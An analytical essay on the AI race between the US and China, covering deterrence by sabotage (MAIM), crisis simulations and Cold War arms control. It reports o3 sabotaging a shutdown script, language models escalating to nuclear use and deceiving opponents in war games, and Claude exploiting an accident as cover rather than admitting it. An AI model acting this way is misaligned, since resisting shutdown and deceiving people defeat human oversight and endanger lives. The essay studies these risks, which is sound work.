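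Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether China would pause. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that claims of such a race come almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Many of these people lobby for technology companies, which have an interest in alarming the government. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened export controls to let some of Nvidia's H200 chips go to China.

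Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a secret programme would leave few public signs. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, sounded much more competitive when he said that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance and was pushing ahead for that reason. Gao is not a government official, and he was describing a response to the United States. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could start one in this way.

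Another reply to Bessent applies even if China does race. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence able to overcome an enemy's armed forces could also overcome those of the country that built it, so the power that motivates the race also makes losing control of the AI so dangerous. They add that even a superintelligence under perfect control would threaten democracy at home, because it would give enormous power to whoever commanded it.

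The argument's logic is hard to fault, but its weight depends on how likely AI is to resist its makers, and the evidence on that is thin. Dodge and Hochberg cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. The tests were contrived, and the model is now old. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The fear is reasonable given these results, but they cannot establish how a superintelligence would behave.

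Dodge and Hochberg conclude from the tests that controlling the spread of advanced AI is extremely important. Yet they also advise the United States to move as quickly as possible, without explaining how it would keep control of what it built.

The nearest they come is the sentence "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". It appears in a part of the article that, as they disclose, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote and they edited. That is a curious origin for this particular advice, though it makes the claim neither truer nor falser. They offer no evidence for it, and whether it is right depends on the attack:

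- Against AI that a rival uses for hacking, there is some support. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, including one that was 27 years old. The company gave selected defenders access first, so that they could make repairs. But an attacker with a similar model can use each flaw until every owner has installed the repair.
- Against biological weapons, a better AI might help to design a vaccine, but people would still have to make it and distribute it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers for this sort of reason.
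- Against AI that has escaped control, the claim is close to circular. A better AI is a defence only if its owners control it, and people fear losing control of exactly such systems.

A government still has a reason to keep competing if it expects its rival to be much more careless, but neither Bessent nor Dodge and Hochberg give evidence of such a difference. Their case is stronger if the main danger is what a hostile government would do with AI that works as intended.

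Opponents of a race can support measures other than one country pausing alone. Rendall and colleagues think the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone, and cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. They suggest that a country could start by paying for safety research and sharing the results, which would help even if nobody else slowed down. Bessent's position would allow a similar step. In November he described an exchange with China of methods for testing advanced models, but made no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

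### Restraint by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using military rivalry as a restraint. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They fear that officials afraid of falling behind would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, just as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states refrain from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it.

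Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning in reply to critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could answer them. It might even make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Rivals could not safely rely on its promise to be peaceful.
2. The most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", by which the authors mean AI research and development that runs without people. It is also a plausible route to losing control, because people would supervise very little of it. Other states therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
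3. Those states prepare to stop it, and they let its owner know that they can.
4. The owner expects to lose the project and does not start the recursion, or chooses a less alarming way to improve its AI.

A threatened state could begin by spying. It could then corrupt a training run, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives as an example of a credible threat. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes more violent options, from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on such an escalation ladder in advance, so that they interpret a small act of sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war.

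*Superintelligence Strategy* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence but denies that it advocates attacks. It describes MAIM as a situation that may soon exist whether or not anyone wants it, and gives advice on keeping it stable. The comparison is only partial, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

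The threat can work only if each state knows roughly how far its rival has got, whether people or machines are doing the research, and which steps would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore recommend ongoing talks about thresholds and, eventually, AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They also advise states against protecting their projects too heavily, since a laboratory that nobody could sabotage would look like a bid for dominance.

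*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that developers' security would then have to be strong enough to keep advanced AI from groups such as terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage their work. Dodge and Hochberg want nearly the opposite, for the United States to deny China as much as it can. A government would find it hard to follow both sets of advice.

### Whether the threat would work

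Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as superintelligence deterrence requires. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether its AI is answering customers' questions or designing its own successor. Even Anthropic could only estimate how much of its own research was led by AI, and a foreign spy would have far less information.

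Even modest error rates could make most of an intelligence agency's alarms false. Suppose that one AI project in 20 is attempting recursive self-improvement, and that the agency detects 90% of these but raises a false alarm about 10% of the others. Among 200 projects, it would correctly identify nine of the ten real attempts and wrongly accuse 19 innocent projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real attempts are rare and evidence is imperfect.

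Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. They are right about the danger, but their reply defends MAIM only if states that accept the idea become better informed before they become readier to attack. The opposite could easily happen, because a state can prepare a cyberattack alone but must negotiate an inspection with others.

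Setting a threshold for a response is another difficulty. David Abecassis takes this up in *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. Deterrence ordinarily requires, among other things, a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. Abecassis thinks recursive self-improvement could run its course in days or weeks, before a rival could act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress might take about a year and a half to become ten times faster, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's timeline better than Abecassis's. But the estimate is uncertain, and a rival would lose some of that time before noticing the acceleration.

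Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The cases also differ because a government knows when it has ordered an attack on a grid, whereas its laboratories may automate their research a few per cent at a time, with no single decision that anyone would recognise as crossing a line. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would not work. They prefer full automation of AI research, which is easier to define but perhaps just as hard to detect.

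The best-supported part of the proposal is that today's AI projects are easy to damage. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Their chips come through a fragile supply chain, and Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories remarkably lax. These weaknesses may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They raise this as an objection to international limits on AI, but it applies equally to sabotage, because a saboteur cannot disable computers scattered across hundreds of ordinary buildings. A developer could also scatter its computers on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that protective measures take time and money, which would set the developer back. They claim only that MAIM could hold for some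 years, until states can build something easier to verify.

A more basic objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. If a state stops its project, it loses the project, which is also what happens if it carries on and a rival wrecks it. So it may as well carry on. Some simple algebra makes the point exact. Let victory be worth 1 and stopping be worth 0, and suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and then costs the racer an additional amount *c*. Carrying on is worth (1 − *q*) − *qc*, so the threat deters only if

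*c* > (1 − *q*) / *q*.

To deter a state from racing, the loss from a failed bid must be at least 11% of the value of victory if sabotage works nine times in ten, and at least the full value if it works half the time. Quiet damage to a training run would probably cause a far smaller loss than that, so an unreliable saboteur would have to threaten something more violent. These figures assume that a state neither gains nor loses by stopping. If it expects its rival to continue, stopping is itself a loss, and the loss from a failed bid would have to be larger still.

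Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing every attempt. They argue that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Other states could then, they say, consider "sober next steps", which presumably include force. The argument may well be right, but it is a weaker claim than that MAIM would deter such a state.

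The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) argue that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence stable, including a clear trigger and a reliable response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out the sabotage. But their reply addresses only the decision to start a project. After an attack, the victim still has to decide whom to blame and whether to retaliate.

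Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely and MAIM less credible. But if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as leaders did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the risk, since it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China and the United States could already fight over it.

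Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that security officials understand the stakes, and Bessent's remarks give them some support. He says that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. He may only mean to win an argument about data centres, but an official in Beijing could conclude the same about the United States pulling ahead. That conclusion is the first step of the MAIM argument, and it would give China a reason to prepare sabotage.

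Such preparations would make an accident like the one at Hugging Face more dangerous. If a stray Chinese AI agent damaged an American training cluster, Washington could mistake it for the first step in a deliberate escalation and respond before anyone in China knew whose agent it was.

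## Simulated crises and tabletop exercises

As far as is known, no government has had to decide whether a deadly AI accident was an act of war. Researchers study how such a decision might go by having people play out an imaginary crisis or having AI models play national leaders. Exercises with people are useful for finding which plans and procedures a government lacks. Simulations with AI models show what could go wrong if leaders let such models advise them or make their decisions.

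### Officials facing an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, for a total of 50. They played the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Seventeen were current or former government principals and staff, and the rest were analysts.

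The players first learn that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players hear that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

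Before they knew this, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to mobilise against a possible Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected a stray AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both, since the government would be asking Beijing for help just after sending warships towards Taiwan. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also made them favour more aggressive responses. A slow investigation could therefore push a government towards force even if nobody had concluded that a rival was responsible.

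The players found some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. But they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how to shut down only the dangerous machines. They also doubted that the government could arrange this with the companies at short notice.

Once the players knew that a runaway AI was to blame, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications by then, so a hotline that relied on those networks might fail when it was needed.

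This is some evidence that a shared danger makes American officials want to cooperate, but there was no Chinese team, so nobody could refuse on China's behalf, ask for something in return, or suspect that the United States had released the agents itself. The organisers also told the players as a fact that AI was responsible, which removed the uncertainty that had divided them. RAND had invited some of the policymakers because they were interested in AI. The exercise therefore cannot show how often real governments would cooperate.

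Although players wanted to cooperate, they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. In every session, some also wanted to respond to the runaway AI by quickly developing AI for cyberdefence.

RAND has since repeated the format. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine crisis scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. More sessions should make the list of missing procedures more reliable. They would reveal more about cooperation if Chinese officials or scholars played China, perhaps as part of the existing unofficial dialogues.

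### Playing out the race

In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to develop AI, players represent the United States, China and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. It concludes that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risk, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align. The people who ran the games also became more worried that an AI race could lead to military conflict.

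These conclusions are informed judgements from a structured discussion with three senior facilitators, not a count of how often players cooperated after an AI went out of control. A game's rules also determine how dangerous haste is. If careless development usually ends in disaster in the game, players will probably learn to value cooperation, whether or not the real technology is that dangerous. The games are more useful for showing how an agreement might come under strain, for instance when a company's interests diverge from its government's.

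### AI models as national leaders

The earliest of these studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had five AI models run eight imaginary countries in simulations that started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), tension rose at first in every scenario, and no model reduced it over the course of a simulation. The escalation followed no predictable pattern.

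*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, but the models could be more aggressive on the others. How aggressive they were depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion between players or just for the team's decision.

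*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear powers in a setting resembling the early Cold War. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

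At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing badly.

Twelve games had a deadline, and the results were very different in those games:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
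|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games in which a model played against a copy of itself.)

GPT-5.2 changed the most under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, including a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike. These stakes could explain part of the change, and Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate their effect from that of the deadlines. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise estimates.

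If the effect is real, it is a problem for armed forces, because lack of time is a main reason for delegating decisions to AI. A model that seems restrained when tested without time pressure could behave quite differently when a commander needs a fast decision.

Payne also included accidents. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of turning out one to three steps more severe than the model intended, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and models sometimes tried to exploit them. Claude, for example, reasoned that its opponent would take an accident for a deliberate move, which gave it cover for a real nuclear threat. This is disturbing for the problem of stray AI agents, because Claude tried to exploit the accident instead of admitting it.

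Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents of this kind. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents, and its title echoes the sort of headline this result invites. Three cases are too few to establish a two-to-one ratio, and the ratio also depends heavily on the odds Payne chose.

### Same model, different results

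A much larger study in August 2026 found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models single questions instead of a continuing game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

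GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap in its results. A game offers many chances to use a weapon, but that explains only part of the gap. Payne's games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns on average, so a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 20% of those games. GPT-5.2 used them in all of its games with deadlines.

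The rules of Payne's game probably contributed to the escalation. They gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough gain won the game, so escalating was often good strategy. The instructions for one scenario also included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer some support for the view that the game's design causes the escalation. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI models play two nuclear states with a border dispute. When the models could write their own moves and set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used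 nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the freedom to write moves explains why their results differed from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible but incomplete if the same model holds back in one test and escalates in another. The game could determine when a tendency learned in training appears.

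Small changes in a question also affect the answer. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Real differences in doctrine may explain some of this gap. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by about eight percentage points, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent, in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

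When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Asking repeatedly would reveal this instability, but, as League and Dawson point out, it cannot reveal a bias that a model has every time.

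How much newer models have improved is unclear. Payne's models planned deceptions and discussed their credibility at length, and those that Jensen and colleagues tested almost always avoided nuclear use. But the 2024 studies used different scenarios and rules, so the difference in results may not come from the models. Newer models are still unpredictable, as Rivera and colleagues found earlier ones to be.

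### What this means for real decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Payne likewise told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is concerned that models already advise the people who plan strategy. Neither his games nor Jensen and colleagues' questions included a human who could reject the advice, so they show what a model might recommend but not what a government would do with it.

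Panda and Reddie add that games between AI models are a poor guide to how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found a related weakness when human players faced an AI model playing Russia in an Arctic crisis. The model put real pressure on the players, but commercial models tended to portray the state as too rational and could neglect its leaders' psychology and political volatility. This supports the worry that an AI adviser might misjudge a frightened or erratic opponent. Payne's models similarly misjudged each other. In one game, Claude mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve and then lost to a sudden nuclear threat.

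These results are a reason for caution about delegating military decisions to AI, but they are not evidence about recursive self-improvement. The models made decisions that the researchers had asked them to make. They did not improve themselves during play or escape anyone's control.

The simulations have some bearing on AI advice about negotiations. Jensen and colleagues also asked whether a state should cooperate with agreements that limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM and Gemini chose not to cooperate about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 chose to cooperate in more than half of their answers. But these were the only two options. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation. An official who asked a model for a yes or no could therefore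 get a no even if the model would have supported a deal with inspections or reciprocal steps.

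## Past arms control that began with a shared fear

The Cold War record of American and Soviet leaders is a better test than simulated crises of whether fear of catastrophe makes rivals cooperate, because players in a simulation know that nobody will die.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that governance often emerges once people perceive an extreme risk, and cite nuclear arms control and the 1972 ban on biological weapons. They also draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that it is easier to protect humanity by identifying evils to avoid than goods to achieve. If he was right, two governments with opposite aims could still agree on what would ruin them both.

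Their argument is about human control of force. They worry about what people will do with AI that acts too fast for anyone to supervise, and dismiss machines that decide to exterminate humanity as a fantasy. They show that fear preceded some agreements, but a fair test also has to include fears that led to no agreement and agreements that were broken.

### The Baruch Plan

In late 1945 many Americans expected the next major war to wipe out cities and kill millions. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb campaigned for "international control", under which a world body would keep atomic energy peaceful. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this radical idea became official American policy within a year.

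A State Department committee completed a detailed plan in March 1946. Its advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspections alone would not be enough, so the plan called for a UN agency to own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. The agency would spread the plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. An article from Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the agency would also do research, because people who only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

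Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June, made it harsher. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment, which might include atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans did not know about its scientific progress and its uranium. The plan asked it to disclose both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

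The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States had at the time, within three months, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

Stalin does not seem to have shared the fear. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite find that he feared neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race. Hiroshima was a clear warning, but he responded with a crash programme to build his own bomb. When foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. This history is a reason to doubt that a terrible AI accident would frighten governments into an agreement.

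Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin's public statements were a poor guide to his intentions. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Work on the Soviet bomb continued throughout. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

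Many American officials were also less afraid than their proposals suggested, because they expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. A joke in Washington held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

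Some people were afraid enough to want a war. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to give Moscow an ultimatum: accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Proposals like this gave the Soviet Union good reason to refuse inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington, because inspectors would have learned where those facilities were, making them easier to attack.

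Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to cause it. The case therefore cannot prove that a stronger shared fear would have saved the plan, but it does show that a government can propose sweeping controls, citing a common danger, while still expecting to win the race.

### The hotline and the accidents agreement

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals, and either could start a war by mistake. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct communications link, the hotline. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department account, reports that Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about American ships in the Mediterranean.

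Both sides raised the danger of accidental war again in the early sessions of the talks on limiting strategic weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) describes "a degree of mutual concern" that made an agreement look possible. They signed one on 30 September 1971, promising to:

- tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, with the weapon's owner trying to make it harmless;
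- report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war;
- announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory towards the other side;
- maintain their own safeguards against accidents, and improve them "as it deems necessary".

The agreement did not provide for inspectors or penalties, and neither side gave up any weapons. Some of the promises did not need inspectors. Each side's warning systems would probably detect an unannounced missile launch by the other, and a government with a stray missile would badly want its rival to know that it was a mistake. But neither side could tell whether the other was neglecting its safeguards.

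No accidental nuclear war followed, but there are too many other possible reasons for that to credit these agreements. Better evidence of their value is that governments kept using and improving them. They modernised the hotline three times and agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications. Barack Obama used the hotline in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election by hacking, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. A 1973 agreement that promised restraint in more general terms had little effect.

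The duty to report unidentified objects may be the most useful precedent for AI accidents, because it falls on whoever sees something strange, whether or not they know where it came from. A duty on the owner fails if the owner has not noticed the accident, as happened with OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face could have reported the agents' intrusion as soon as it found it.

### The ban on biological weapons

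When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for a treaty, he described a fear much like the one people now have about AI. He warned that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. Weapons with unpredictable effects are of limited use to a general, so the United States probably gave up little of military value. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, as recorded by the Office of the Historian, confined American work to defence, but researchers could still study offensive methods if they needed to know what to defend against.

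The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. But it had no inspection body. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members promised to consult each other about problems and to cooperate with any investigation that the UN Security Council started. The Soviet Union could veto such an investigation.

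The Soviet Union was massively expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Atlantic Council says the secret network, Biopreparat, employed about 60,000 people. Its staff turned smallpox and Marburg virus into weapons at sites nominally for vaccine work, as Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) explains. Smallpox spreads from person to person, so they were preparing the kind of epidemic Nixon had described. The Soviet leaders either did not share his fear or were more afraid of being without the weapon.

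In 1979 anthrax killed people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed tainted meat, while American intelligence suspected an accidental release from a military facility. The Americans were right, but this was confirmed only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The deaths of its own citizens did not persuade the Soviet government to end Biopreparat, its biological weapons program, which continued until 1992.

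Kritski and Almeida present the convention as a success and do not mention the Soviet programme. The convention did establish a norm, as the Soviet Union showed by hiding its violation instead of defending it. But the norm did not restrain the rival that most worried Washington. Negotiators later spent about a decade trying to add verification, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

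Sverdlovsk also shows that a ban can discourage governments from reporting accidents. By reporting the anthrax leak, Moscow would have admitted to breaking a treaty, whereas a government that reported a nuclear accident under the 1971 agreement admitted only to the accident, since its weapons were legal. A moratorium on superintelligence could create the same problem, because a laboratory secretly violating it would have a strong reason to hide an accident. Negotiators who want both a ban and honest reports might have to offer some immunity to states that report promptly.

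### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, American scientists including Carl Sagan published climate models suggesting that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and cool much of the Earth. The attacking country would then suffer even if its victim never fired back. Of the fears in these four cases, this one most resembles the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence, because the danger comes from a state's own success as well as from its enemy.

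American government scientists took the idea of nuclear winter seriously. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that a nuclear exchange could dramatically affect temperatures, and a 1988 study by several agencies projected severe disruption to food supplies, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, was then promoting missile defence and looked for ways to refute or weaken the findings, according to an account on Portside. Later models predicted milder cooling, which some called "nuclear autumn", but the journalist Andrew Revkin told The World (2016) that the idea had already served its purpose by then.

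It is hard to show that the idea of nuclear winter changed what leaders did. Ronald Reagan mentioned it in February 1985, when he said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no winner. The physicist Frank von Hippel told the documentary producer Retro Report that Mikhail Gorbachev had testified that it increased his concern about nuclear war. But leaders' later accounts of their own motives are weak evidence. American intelligence analysts had good information about Soviet research and had questioned a Soviet scientist who defected, yet they wrote that Soviet leaders' private perceptions "are not known". Their study is available on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

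In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a class of missiles, with inspectors to check that both sides complied. Fear of nuclear winter is only one of several possible explanations for the treaty. Some Americans credit their country's military strength, although Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders have denied that it intimidated them. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that American officials responded to critics of the arms race. The prospect of nuclear winter could have mattered indirectly, by giving those critics a better argument. The treaty left most nuclear warheads in place, so it did little to prevent a nuclear winter.

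Soviet scientists could study the climate themselves and did not have to take an American's word for the danger, which is encouraging for AI. But evidence about recursive self-improvement is harder to share, because so much of it is inside the companies that build the most advanced systems.

### The case that arms control fails between enemies

Dodge and Hochberg interpret history in nearly the opposite way to Kritski and Almeida. They claim that China would cheat on an AI treaty, and they cite several precedents besides the Soviet record.

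The Treaty of Versailles limited German forces after the First World War. The other parties knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to enforce it, which suggests that better inspections would not have been enough. This is a serious warning, but it has little to do with shared fear, since the victors had imposed the limits on a defeated country.

Their second precedent is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that such schemes spread a dangerous technology instead of restraining it. The example is a fair objection to Chinese proposals for sharing AI technology, and perhaps to careless sharing of safety methods. It is a much weaker objection to a hotline, an accident report or a halt in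 development, because none of these gives a rival dangerous technology.

They also rely on Colin Gray, a strategist whose 1992 book *House of Cards* argued that arms control must fail. They summarize him as saying that meaningful limits between adversaries with different strategic cultures are politically impossible. The Baruch Plan and the biological weapons ban fit this claim well, and the hotline does not contradict it because it limits nothing.

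The 1987 missile treaty is a harder case for Gray. A defender could reply that relations were already improving, so the two countries were no longer true adversaries, but explaining every successful treaty this way would make the thesis impossible to refute. A more modest version seems right: governments rarely accept limits that would stop them from getting what they most want from a rivalry. Whether limits on AI would do that depends on whether both governments think they could control the AI they are racing to build.

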